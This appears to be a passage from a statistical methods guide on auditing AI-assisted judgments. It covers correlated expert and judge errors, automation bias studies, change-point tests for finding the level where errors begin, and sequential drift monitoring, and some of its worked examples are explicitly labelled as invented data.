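The double-audit formulas depend most heavily on independence. In general, if $b$ is the share of items on which the expert and the assisted judgment are both wrong, then

$$d = e + a - 2b,$$

and independence is the special case $b = ea$. Take $e = 15\%$ and $a = 10\%$. Independent errors would coincide on 1.5% of items and give a disagreement rate of 22%. If the two are instead wrong together on 8% of items, the disagreement rate is $15 + 10 - 16 = 9\%$. The level looks much healthier than it is.

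A lab that knew the true $a$ would get a corrected error rate of $(0.09-0.10)/0.80 = -1.25\%$ and realize that something was wrong. But it would normally estimate $a$ from double audits, and experts who share mistakes with the AI probably share some with each other. Suppose both experts are wrong together on 6% of items. They then disagree on $10 + 10 - 12 = 8\%$ of items, and the formula gives an auditor error rate of 4.2% and an assisted error rate of 5.3%, which looks plausible but is about a third of the true rate.

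The judge and the expert can make the same errors without either copying the other. Suppose one experiment in five has a serious flaw. The level-1 judge misses half of the flaws and makes no other mistakes, so $e = 10\%$. Experts miss 30% of the flaws and wrongly fault 5% of the sound experiments, so $a = 6\% + 4\% = 10\%$. Even if the judge and the expert miss flaws independently, both miss the same flaw on $0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 = 3\%$ of items. The disagreement rate is then 14%, and the double-audit formula with the correct $a$ gives $0.04/0.80 = 5\%$, half the real error rate. Their errors overlap because both people and models find flaws easier to miss than to invent. Hard items have a similar effect because everyone does badly on them, which is a reason to analyze easy and hard items separately.

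Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe the problem for AI systems that improve themselves using a judge. If the auditor shares a fraction $\lambda$ of the judge's bias, the audited improvement is off by $\lambda$ times the growth in that bias. Fresh test items don't help, because the bias is in the grader. They also argue that $\lambda$ can be measured only against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a check that a computer can run or a panel of experts with known agreement.

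### What the verdicts alone can't settle

Without independence, $e$ can be anything from $|d-a|$ to $d+a$, even if $a$ is known exactly. In the example with 9% disagreement and a 10% auditor error rate, that range is 1% to 19%. Double audits also give only a lower bound on $a$. When two experts disagree, exactly one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least $q/2$, or 12.75% at level 3, but they could also both be wrong in any number of the cases where they agree.

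Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies how to estimate the share of items with some property, such as toxicity, from any number of AI verdicts. It shows that if the errors may depend on each other in any way, the verdicts are compatible with every share from 0 to 100%, because they might have the same pattern whether or not the property is present. Assuming that the verdicts lean at least weakly toward the truth doesn't help, since "weakly" allows no lean at all. The same mathematics applies to human verdicts.

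Calibration data from outside the audit can put useful limits on the error rate. Suppose a calibration set shows that experts contradict at least 80% of wrong assisted judgments and accept at least 90% of right ones. If the disagreement rate is 20%, the error rate is at least $(0.20+0.90-1)/0.90 = 11.1\%$ and at most $0.20/0.80 = 25\%$. These limits hold however much the experts' mistakes overlap with the AI's, because the 80% figure already includes the effect of that overlap. However, the calibration set has to contain mistakes that the AI actually makes, because experts may catch 95% of crude planted errors but only half of the natural ones.

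The older alternative is a latent-class model, which treats the true answer as a hidden variable and infers it from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), for medical records in which a patient's true state is unavailable. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, usually the majority verdict. It estimates each observer's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

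Estimating the raters' error rates without knowing the true answers requires at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns. Two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce four patterns, which give three independent frequencies. There are five unknowns: the share of true "yes" answers and two error rates per rater. A third rater brings both numbers to seven. An assisted judgment and a double audit together provide three raters, so a lab that has followed the advice so far already has the data. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) uses two raters and two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. For an audit, the populations might be studies from a careful agent and from a sloppy one.

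Both methods assume that the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. This assumption is weaker than the independence assumed by the double-audit formulas, and it allows for the example in which flaws are easier to miss. It fails if a judge and an expert overlook the same leak for the same reason. With exactly as many unknowns as frequencies, the model has no data left over to test the assumption, so it can fit perfectly and still be badly wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer doubt that AI models satisfy the assumption, because the models share training data and benchmarks.

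Hui and Walter's design also requires each rater to be equally accurate in both populations. The sorting step in *CoCoReviewBench* would not meet this condition, because it was much less accurate for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

### Hiding the assisted judgment from the expert

An expert who sees the assisted judgment may adopt it. If experts at level 3 did so on half of the items, the disagreement rate would fall from 20% to 10% even though no judgment had improved. Hiding the assisted judgment from the experts prevents this, and there is strong evidence that such blinding matters.

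In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
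| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop somewhat exaggerates the harm because the baseline is reading with correct suggestions, which presumably helped, rather than unaided reading. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was also simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a deployed tool. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The protection that seniority gives seems to vary by task, so a lab shouldn't rely on it when it can hide the verdict instead.

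Giving people time to check isn't a reliable substitute either. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The participants were not specialists, but an auditor who sees a verdict before looking for evidence is in much the same position.

### Several experts on the same items

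Experts disagree often enough that one expert's opinion is a poor substitute for the truth. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from medicine. In one, an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and judged which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

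Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and "slight to fair" usually means a kappa between 0 and 0.4. If half of the warnings were meaningful and the urologists erred independently at the same rate $a$, kappa would be $(1-2a)^2$, and a kappa of at most 0.4 would mean that each urologist was wrong at least 18% of the time.

Experts can agree more closely when they apply clear written standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between experts of 0.69 to 0.83 on the quality of news sources and 0.72 on neutrality, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The experts applied standards that the team had revised until people could use them consistently.

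A majority vote reduces noise quickly if the experts' errors are independent. With $a = 15\%$, a majority of three experts is wrong 6.1% of the time, and a majority of seven 1.2%. One study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite used at least seven ophthalmologists per image to validate a model that reads retinal photographs.

However, panels may not be the best use of money for estimating an error rate. If $a$ is known exactly, 600 expert verdicts at level 3 give a standard error of 2.3 points when used as single audits and 2.6 points when used as 200 panels of three. Panels do better when $a$ is uncertain. If the lab believes that $a$ is 13% when it is really 15%, the estimate from single audits is off by 2.3 points and the estimate from panels by 1.4. A reasonable compromise is to audit most items once and a random subset two or three times.

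Majority voting increases errors on any kind of item that each voter usually gets wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme example of a small model that accepted 78.6% of wrong answers. Asking it many times and taking the majority would push that figure toward 100%. Experts are rarely that bad, but a whole panel can make the same mistake on the same kind of item.

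### Settling errors and keeping real differences

When two experts disagree, a third can often establish who was right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did this for a survey of 114 papers. An AI-assisted first pass and an independent human each coded a random sample of 30 papers on 30 points, and they differed on 177 of the 900 codes. A third reader checked the papers without knowing which codes came from whom, and agreed with the human 174 times. Almost all of the 19.7% disagreement rate came from errors in the AI-assisted coding, which can't be calculated from the rate alone.

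Some disagreements have no single right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish these from disagreements in which one of the clinicians must be mistaken. If clinicians disagree about whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them is wrong, and the disagreement would be adjudicated. If they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, they may have good reasons to differ, so Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep the spread of opinion and report whether the AI falls within it. Goldfarb and colleagues also recognize what they call reasonable pluralism, but they send those cases to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. A majority vote is convenient for training a judge, which requires one label per item, but it is the wrong choice for an audit because it records a defensible minority view as a mistake.

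The distinction also affects the correction. Suppose 32 of the 51 disagreements between experts at level 3 are on open questions, meaning those with more than one defensible answer. Setting those aside leaves 19 disagreements in 168 items, and $a$ falls from 15% to 6%. The disagreement rate $d$ then has to be measured without open questions too. The lab should sort the questions before the audit, because experts sometimes agree on an open question, and sorting only the disagreements would miss it.

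### Checking some of the agreements

Adjudicating disagreements can't uncover an error that both sides made. In the survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the third reader didn't review the 723 codes on which the first two passes agreed. If 5% of those were wrong, the human coder's error count would rise from 3 to about 39.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of agreements for this reason, with auditors who don't know the AI's verdict. Together with adjudication, this review gives the error rate without assuming independence. At the level with 9% disagreement and a true error rate of 15%, adjudication would find that the assisted judgment was wrong in 7 of the 9 percentage points of disagreement. A careful review of 100 agreements would find about 9 errors, since both sides are wrong in 8 of the 91 points of agreement. The total error rate is then $e = 7\% + 0.91 \times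 8.8\% \approx 15\%$. The reviewer needs a better method than the original audit, such as rerunning the code, or may repeat the mistake that both sides made.

The review should also look at the reasons given for each judgment. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of answers to patients in which clinicians and AI judges who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely named the same omission. A yes-or-no comparison counts these cases as agreement, though one of the two may have been right by accident.

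### When the experts are least reliable at the top

People depend most on assisted judgments at the higher levels, where experts are probably worst at auditing them. According to research summarized by Goldfarb and colleagues, expert judgment can be trusted only when the subject contains regularities that people can learn and the experts have had long practice with feedback. Checking whether a table matches the logs easily meets these conditions, but deciding whether a novel study supports its conclusion often doesn't, because feedback arrives years later or never.

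The number of audits needed then rises steeply. The table shows how many single audits it takes to estimate an assisted error rate of 7% with a standard error of 2 points, assuming that errors are independent and the lab already knows the auditor error rate.

| Auditor error rate | Two experts disagree | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 160 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 310 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 810 |
| 30% | 42% | 3,400 |
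| 40% | 48% | 15,200 |

The fourth row is realistic: the experts who compared research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* disagreed at exactly that rate.

Giving the experts AI assistance may well make them more accurate, but it also makes them more likely to share the AI's mistakes, which lowers the disagreement rate without making the evaluations any better. Recchia and colleagues call the general problem a dependency trap, in which people want AI help where human judgment is unreliable but need human judgment to know whether the help is any good. They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. They found that the gain probably came from things the people knew and the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. If an auditor at the top level does need help, arguments for both answers are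 safer than a verdict. In another experiment by the same team, such arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, although not overall.

It is usually better to find the true answer for a few items without relying on opinion. Surgical risk calculators can be checked this way because hospitals record whether each patient died or had complications. For a research claim, the nearest equivalent is to rerun the study from scratch. That is expensive, but if experts are wrong 30% of the time, 40 items settled this way estimate the error rate as precisely as about 850 ordinary audits.

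## Comparing levels to find where the errors begin

Suppose a lab has finished a batch of 200 audits at each of five levels. The data are invented.

| Level | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 of 200 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 18 of 200 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 17 of 200 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 34 of 200 | 17.0% |
| 4 | 41 of 200 | 20.5% |

The experts verified the inputs to every audited judgment, so none of these disagreements comes from an inherited error. The experts' own error rate is the same at every level, so it can't create a difference between levels.

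The error rates look flat up to level 2 and roughly double at level 3, but chance alone can produce an apparent step like this. The lab needs to know how likely that is and which other levels might be the real onset. The calculations below are for a finished batch; repeating them after every few audits would raise the false-alarm rate.

### Fitting a single change

The simplest model assumes one disagreement rate for all levels below the onset and another for the onset level and all levels above it. With five levels there are four possible onsets, since level 0 has no lower level to compare with.

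For each onset, the lab pools the levels on either side and asks how well two rates explain the counts. If $x$ of $n$ audits are disagreements, the log-likelihood at the best-fitting rate is

$$\ell(n, x) = x \ln\frac{x}{n} + (n-x)\ln\left(1 - \frac{x}{n}\right),$$

leaving out a constant that cancels later. The likelihood-ratio statistic for an onset is twice the gain from using two rates instead of one. For an onset at level 3, the lower levels have 51 disagreements in 600 audits and the upper ones 75 in 400, so the statistic is

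$$2\,[\ell(600, 51) + \ell(400, 75) - \ell(1000, 126)] = 2\,(-174.49 - 193.03 + 378.71) = 22.4.$$

| Onset | Below the onset | From the onset up | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 16 of 200 (8.0%) | 110 of 800 (13.8%) | 5.3 |
| Level 2 | 34 of 400 (8.5%) | 92 of 600 (15.3%) | 10.6 |
| Level 3 | 51 of 600 (8.5%) | 75 of 400 (18.8%) | 22.4 |
| Level 4 | 85 of 800 (10.6%) | 41 of 200 (20.5%) | 12.8 |

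Level 3 fits best by a wide margin. All four statistics are above 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off for a test of one extra rate, even though at most one of the four onsets can be right. An onset placed one level too high or too low still separates mostly good levels from mostly bad ones, so its statistic is also large.

Other statistics can do the same job, such as the cumulative sum, which tracks how far the running count of disagreements is from its expected value. Worsley (1983), in *The Power of Likelihood Ratio and Cumulative Sum Tests for a Change*, found that the likelihood ratio is slightly less likely than the cumulative sum to detect a change near the middle of a sequence but much more likely to detect one near the ends. The likelihood ratio is therefore the better default here, because half of the possible onsets in a stack of five levels are at an end.

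### Why 3.84 is the wrong cut-off

The 3.84 threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution and applies when the lab names the onset before looking at the data. If the lab instead tries all four onsets and reports the best, it has four chances of a false alarm. These chances don't simply add up, because the four statistics overlap, but the largest still exceeds 3.84 about 15% of the time in a stack with no bad level.

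The problem is that the onset is defined only if the error rate changes. When every level has the same rate, there is no onset to estimate, and the standard theory no longer covers the test. *Admissibility of the likelihood ratio test when a nuisance parameter is present* (1996) addresses this class of problem, in which the likelihood ratio loses its usual chi-squared distribution. Economists face the same problem when they search for the date of a break in a series such as GDP, and Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, warns that the correct critical values are much larger than the chi-squared ones.

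Simulation gives the right cut-off for the audits:

1. Keep the totals, 126 disagreements in 1,000 audits, and deal the disagreements out to the audits at random.
2. Calculate the statistic for all four onsets and write down the largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

For five equal levels, the value is about 5.9. A value as high as the observed 22.4 would occur by chance roughly once in 100,000 batches.

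The higher cut-off matters more in small batches. With 50 audits per level and the same rates, every statistic would be a quarter as large, and the largest would be 5.6. A lab using a cut-off of 3.84 would report a bad level, while one using 5.9 would collect more audits.

Ellenberger, Lausen and Friede (2020), in *Exact change point detection with improved power in small-sample binomial sequences*, advise against simulated cut-offs, partly because two people running the same analysis can get different answers. Saving the random seed mostly fixes that, but the exact calculation is also easy with only five levels. Worsley's procedure goes through the sequence one step at a time, calculating the probability that no onset so far has crossed the cut-off, given the number of disagreements so far. Ellenberger and colleagues also point out that with few audits or few disagreements, the statistic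 in an exact test can take only a few different values, so a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate may have an actual rate well under 5% and miss changes as a result. Large-sample formulas don't solve this problem, because they are also inaccurate when there are few audits or disagreements.

### Which other onsets remain plausible

A cut-off of 5.9 determines whether there is a change, but not whether the change begins at level 3 rather than at level 2 or 4.

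The usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus some error, works badly for the level where errors begin. Siegmund (1987) explains in *Confidence Sets in Change-Point Problems* that the usual theory fails because the likelihood isn't smooth in the position of a change. For a shift between two known distributions, Siegmund found that at high confidence an interval centered on the best-fitting position is about twice as long as it needs to be. It is better to test each position separately and keep those the data don't rule out. The resulting set can have gaps, since the likelihood may have two peaks.

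*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) gives a way to do this without assuming a particular distribution. If the onset were level 4, levels 0 to 3 would all have the same disagreement rate, and their 85 disagreements would be equally likely to fall on any of their 800 audits. So the lab shuffles the results among those 800 audits, leaves level 4's results unchanged, and checks how often some other onset beats level 4 by at least as much as level 3 does in the real data. This happens in about 1 shuffle in 1,000, so level 4 is not a plausible onset.

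To test an onset at level 2, the lab shuffles levels 0 and 1 among themselves, and levels 2 to 4 among themselves. The probability is again about 1 in 1,000, and it is lower for an onset at level 1. Level 3 is the only remaining candidate at both 95% and 99% confidence.

Hore and Ramdas add 1 to both the number of successful shuffles and the total, so the calculated probability is never zero. They also prove that every method with the same guarantee is a version of theirs. For yes-or-no audits, the shuffle is equivalent to Siegmund's method for unknown rates, which holds fixed the number of disagreements on each side of the supposed onset.

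A quicker check is to turn the likelihoods into weights that add up to 100%. Level 3 gets 98.9%, level 4 gets 0.8%, level 2 gets 0.3% and level 1 gets almost nothing. With a quarter of the audits and the same rates, the weights would be 61%, 18%, 14% and 7%, in the same order, so a batch that small would leave much more doubt about where the errors begin. These weights are only approximate confidence levels, because the two rates are estimates.

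Both calculations assume exactly one change, but the rates may not jump at any level. Suppose they climbed steadily, with 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 disagreements at levels 0 to 4. An onset at level 2 would score 5.9 and one at level 3 would score 5.6. A lab that trusted the model would look for a fault at one of those levels, even though the rate rises by the same 2 points from each level to the next.

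### Stepping down from the top

Drug researchers have a similar problem when they look for the lowest dose that has an effect. They give groups of patients increasing doses and compare each group with a control group that got no drug. In 1971 the statistician D. A. Williams proposed starting with the highest dose and working down until a group no longer differs from the control. The same idea works for levels, with level 0 as the control.

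A simple version tests the top level against level 0 and moves down one level each time the test finds a rise. For level 3, the two samples have 50 disagreements in 400 audits, or 12.5%, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.170 - 0.080}{\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875 \times \frac{2}{200}}} = \frac{0.090}{0.0331} = 2.72.$$

A one-sided test at 5% requires $z$ of at least 1.645. Level 4 passes, with $z = 3.58$, and so does level 3. Level 2 fails, with $z = 0.18$, so the procedure stops without testing level 1. Level 3 is therefore the lowest level shown to be worse than level 0.

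Normally, a lab that runs several tests has to make each one stricter. The common Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by four, raising the threshold for $z$ from 1.645 to 2.24. Stepping down avoids this because it tests the levels in a fixed order. It can't wrongly flag a lower level without first wrongly flagging the highest level that is actually sound, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So the chance of wrongly flagging any level is also at most 5%, however many levels there are. This can decide a close case. With 29 disagreements at level 3 instead of 34, $z$ would be 2.06, which is enough when stepping down but not under Bonferroni.

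The drawback is that the procedure stops at the first sound level and misses any fault below it. Suppose levels 0 to 4 have 16, 34, 16, 16 and 16 disagreements, and only level 1 is bad, perhaps because someone changed what its judges see. The procedure tests level 4, finds no fault and stops. Fitting a single change also misses the fault, because the best split, after level 1 where the rate falls, has a statistic of only 5.4, which is below the cut-off. Four separate tests with the Bonferroni correction would find it, since level 1 has $z = 2.72$.

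This is a realistic worry. Total error rates rise with level even in a healthy stack, so the lab has to compare each level's own error rate, and there is no particular reason to expect that rate to keep rising. Stepping down makes sense if the suspected cause gets stronger at higher levels, as when questions become more abstract. If the suspected cause is a new model or display at one level, separate tests are safer.

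Williams's original test uses the assumed order more fully. Where a higher dose appears to have less effect than a lower one, the test averages the two results. In the audits, disagreements fall from 18 at level 1 to 17 at level 2, so both would count as 17.5. Averaging makes the test more sensitive if the rates really do rise, but it requires special tables of critical values.

### Showing that a level is sound

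Level 2 passed the step-down test because the test found no evidence against it. Passing is weak evidence that a level is sound, since a level with only ten audits would nearly always pass. To show that a level is sound, the lab has to assume that it is unacceptably worse than level 0 and see whether the audits rule that out.

First it has to decide what counts as unacceptable, because no number of audits can prove that two rates are exactly equal. Suppose it will tolerate a rise of less than 8 points. For level 2 the rise is 0.5 points with a standard error of 2.75 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is

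$$0.5 + 1.645 \times 2.75 = 5.0 \text{ points}.$$

That is below 8, so level 2 passes. The table gives the limits for all four levels to two decimals because one is very close to 5.

| Level | Rise over level 0 | Step-down $z$ | Upper limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | not tested | 5.59 points |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 0.18 | 5.03 points |
| 3 | 9.0 points | 2.72 | 14.39 points |
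| 4 | 12.5 points | 3.58 | 18.16 points |

Here the lab tests level 1 first and works upward until a level fails. Each test can again use the full 5%, because the first false certificate could only go to the lowest unacceptable level. With a margin of 8 points, levels 1 and 2 pass and level 3 fails. With a margin of 5 points, level 1 fails and the procedure stops. Level 2 would also have failed, but so narrowly that it might have passed had the limit been calculated another way.

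A lab has to choose the margin before the audits, so it can't switch to 6 points after seeing these results. The best way to choose is to work back from the error rate it can accept at the top level. For example, judgments at level 4 were wrong 15.7% of the time in the earlier invented stack with no bad level. If levels 1 and 2 each used up the whole 8-point margin, raising their own error rates from 4% to 12%, that figure would rise to 25.5%.

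Smaller margins require more audits. If two levels both have a true disagreement rate of 8%, the lab needs about 140 audits at each for an 80% chance of certifying the upper one with a margin of 8 points. It needs about 365 for a margin of 5 points and nearly 2,300 for a margin of 2. Because the margin applies to disagreements rather than errors, an 8-point margin allows actual errors to rise by $8/0.90 = 8.9$ points when the auditor error rate is 5%.

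### Closing in from both sides

The step-down tests show that level 3 is worse than level 0, so the errors begin at level 3 or lower. The certificates show that if they begin at level 1 or 2, the initial rise is less than 8 points. A lab that can tolerate such a rise should look for the fault at level 3.

Each procedure has a 5% chance of error, so the combined conclusion could be wrong up to 10% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the lab can run each at 2.5%, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.96. Level 3 still fails against level 0, with a test statistic of 2.72, and levels 1 and 2 still pass at 8 points, with test statistics of 2.51 and 2.73.

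With a margin of 5 points, the bracket has no lower end, so the onset could be level 1, 2 or 3. The shuffling method picked out level 3 from the same data with 99% confidence, partly because its single-change model assumes that all the bad levels share one rate. Under that assumption, a bad level 2 should have had a rate close to those of levels 3 and 4, and it plainly doesn't. The bracket also allows for a level 2 that is only slightly bad. Some of that 99% confidence therefore comes from the model rather than from the audits.

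With very large samples, a level can fail the comparison with level 0 and still be certified, because the rise in errors found by the audits is real but tolerable. The lab can leave such a level unchanged and continue to monitor it.

### Human accuracy by level in a real experiment

Real batches are often much smaller than 200 per level. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people judged AI answers with the help of AI critiques, had 64 questions in each setting. They came from the hardest part of a Chinese school mathematics exam and from a language test for university students of English. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, but most of the questions were too hard for them. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so multiplying them by 64 gives the number of right answers.

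| Subject and model | Unaided | First-order critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

The largest fall is in the second row. Accuracy on mathematics with the larger model went from 70.3% at second order to 65.6% at third order, which might look like the point where recursive critique stops working. But the fall amounts to three questions. If the two samples were independent, its standard error would be

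$$\sqrt{\frac{0.703 \times 0.297}{64} + \frac{0.656 \times 0.344}{64}} = 0.082,$$

or 8.2 points, against a fall of 4.7. Fitting a single change to the errors at the three critique stages gives a statistic of only 0.3 for an onset at third order.

The other settings don't strengthen the case. Accuracy fell at third order in three of the four, but four coin tosses would give at least three heads 31% of the time. Across the four settings, 165 of 256 answers were right at second order and 164 at third order. In a separate part of the study, where people critiqued other people's work, accuracy rose at third order on both tasks, from 39 to 43 right answers out of 64 in English and from 58 to 60 in mathematics.

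The experiment also does not show that third-order critique is as good as second-order. On mathematics with the larger model, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the fall from second to third order is 18 points. Pooling all 256 answers at each stage and treating them as independent lowers the limit to 7.4 points, which would certify that the fall is under 8 points but not that it is under 5. The pooled limit is generous, because a real gain in English could mask a real fall in mathematics.

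To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 5 points from 70.3%, with a two-sided test at 5% and independent samples, the experiment would have needed

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.703 \times 0.297 + 0.653 \times 0.347)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

questions at each order, about 21 times as many as it had.

### Comparing results on the same questions

The samples weren't independent, because people judged the same questions at each order. A hard question is likely to be hard at both orders, and comparing the two verdicts question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Arawjo recommends within-item comparisons for AI evaluations for this reason.

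What counts then is the share of questions on which the two orders give different results, one right and one wrong. Call it $D$. The required number of questions becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (D - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2}.$$

If results at the two orders were unrelated, $D$ would be about 44% and the comparison would again need 1,370 questions. If $D$ were 20%, about 620 questions would be enough, and if it were 10%, about 310.

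Getting $D$ that low may be hard. Wen and colleagues assigned participants to the stages at random, so different people often answered the same question at different orders. Two people of equal ability will get different questions wrong, and pairing by question doesn't remove that difference. Taking the majority answer from several people at each order would help.

Pairing also can't make the results in the table statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for a fall in mathematics would be strongest if exactly three questions changed, all from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, three changes would all go in the same direction 25% of the time. If more questions changed and some of the changes canceled out, the evidence would be weaker. For the gain of five questions in English, the same calculation gives a probability of at least 6%. It takes at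 least six changes, all in the same direction, to get below 5%.

In an audit, the levels don't share questions, since a level-0 judge checks a table and a level-2 judge weighs a conclusion, but they can share trees. If the lab picks 200 studies and audits one judgment per level from each, a messy study will tend to raise disagreement at every level, and comparing levels within studies removes part of that effect. With a correlation of 0.2 between the results at two levels, 160 studies would be as informative as 200 unrelated audits per level. The shuffles then have to move disagreements only between levels of the same study.

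Using the same trees need not add work at the top level, because each tree has only one question there and 200 audits require 200 trees anyway. The top level is usually the one with too few audits. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and a lab with fewer than 15 finished trees would do better to pool several months of audits before making any comparison with its top level.

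## Testing a level while audits are still arriving

Experts finish their audits one at a time, and a lab that waits for a full batch of 200 may keep using a bad level for weeks. The lab would rather check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear. It can't do this with the tests in the previous section, because their 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the lab chooses the batch size in advance and tests once.

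### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

A lab that runs an ordinary 5% test ten times, at equal intervals as its data grow, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tests 100 times, the chance is about 37%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false alarm is certain if the lab never stops testing. This happens because the running disagreement rate drifts by chance, and a lab that stops at the first alarming value never sees it drift back.

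*Who Drifted* measures the damage by running three detectors on the same data. For every five new items in a stream of 1,200, an AI judge re-scored one item from a set of 200 with fixed human ratings. Each detector tested for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The judge changed after item 300 in some streams and never changed in the others.

The first detector was a z-test at the 5% level on a window of recent gaps, repeated after every new score. The paper calls this the industry default. The second, the Page-Hinkley detector, is related to the CUSUM chart and adds up departures from the expected gap. Its alarm threshold was set using 60 separate unchanged streams, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The third was an e-process, a running score of evidence that a lab can check after every observation, with false alarms also limited to 10%. Each cell in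 the table gives the figure for a dataset of assistant answers, then the figure for a dataset of summaries. Each figure is based on 60 simulated streams.

| | Repeated z-test | Page-Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, unchanged judge | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| Detected: more lenient model version | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Detected: stricter scoring prompt | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
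| Detected: large simulated shift | 73%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test raised an alarm in every stream where the judge changed, but in 16 of 60 streams in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second, the alarm came before the change. These early alarms were its only misses, so its detection rate is the same for every kind of change. Its median delay for the large shift on assistant answers was 40 items, compared with 120 for the e-process and 295 for Page-Hinkley. But it also raised false alarms on most unchanged streams, and a team that gets so many will soon learn to ignore the detector.

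Page-Hinkley kept false alarms under control but missed most of the subtle changes. Its calibration also holds only for streams as long as those used to set the threshold. The e-process needs no calibration streams, and its limit on false alarms applies however long the monitoring lasts.

### Wald's sequential test

The classic solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The lab first chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable disagreement rate. After each audit, it calculates how much more likely the results so far would be under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one, and it stops when this ratio clearly favors either rate.

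Suppose the accepted disagreement rate is 8% and the unacceptable rate is 16%. If auditors err 5% of the time, these correspond to assisted error rates of 3.3% and 12.2%. A running score starts at zero. Each disagreement adds $\ln(0.16/0.08) = 0.693$, because a disagreement is twice as likely at 16% as at 8%. Each agreement adds $\ln(0.84/0.92) = -0.091$, because an agreement is slightly less likely at 16%.

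The lab also chooses two error limits: here, a 5% chance of flagging a level that is really at 8%, and a 10% chance of clearing one that is really at 16%. Wald's boundaries for the score are then

$$\ln\frac{1-0.10}{0.05} = 2.89 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.10}{1-0.05} = -2.25.$$

The lab flags the level if the running total is 2.89 or above, clears it if the total is −2.25 or below, and orders another audit if the total is in between. Five disagreements in a row are enough to flag a level, and 25 agreements in a row to clear it.

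Here is an invented sequence in which experts disagree with the assisted judgment on audits 3, 8, 12, 15, 21, 24 and 26.

| Audit | Disagreements so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 4 | 1.77 |
| 21 | 5 | 2.01 |
| 24 | 6 | 2.52 |
| 26 | 7 | 3.12 |

At audit 3 the score is $0.693 - 2 \times 0.091 = 0.51$. It falls by 0.091 with each agreement and rises by 0.693 with each disagreement. Audit 26 raises it from 2.43 to 3.12, and the lab stops and flags the level.

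Most runs take longer. If the true rate is 16%, the score rises by an average of $0.16 \times 0.6931 - 0.84 \times 0.0910 = 0.0345$ per audit. It finishes near 2.89 in 90% of runs and near −2.25 in the other 10%, for an average of 2.376, so the expected number of audits is about

$$\frac{2.376}{0.0345} \approx 69.$$

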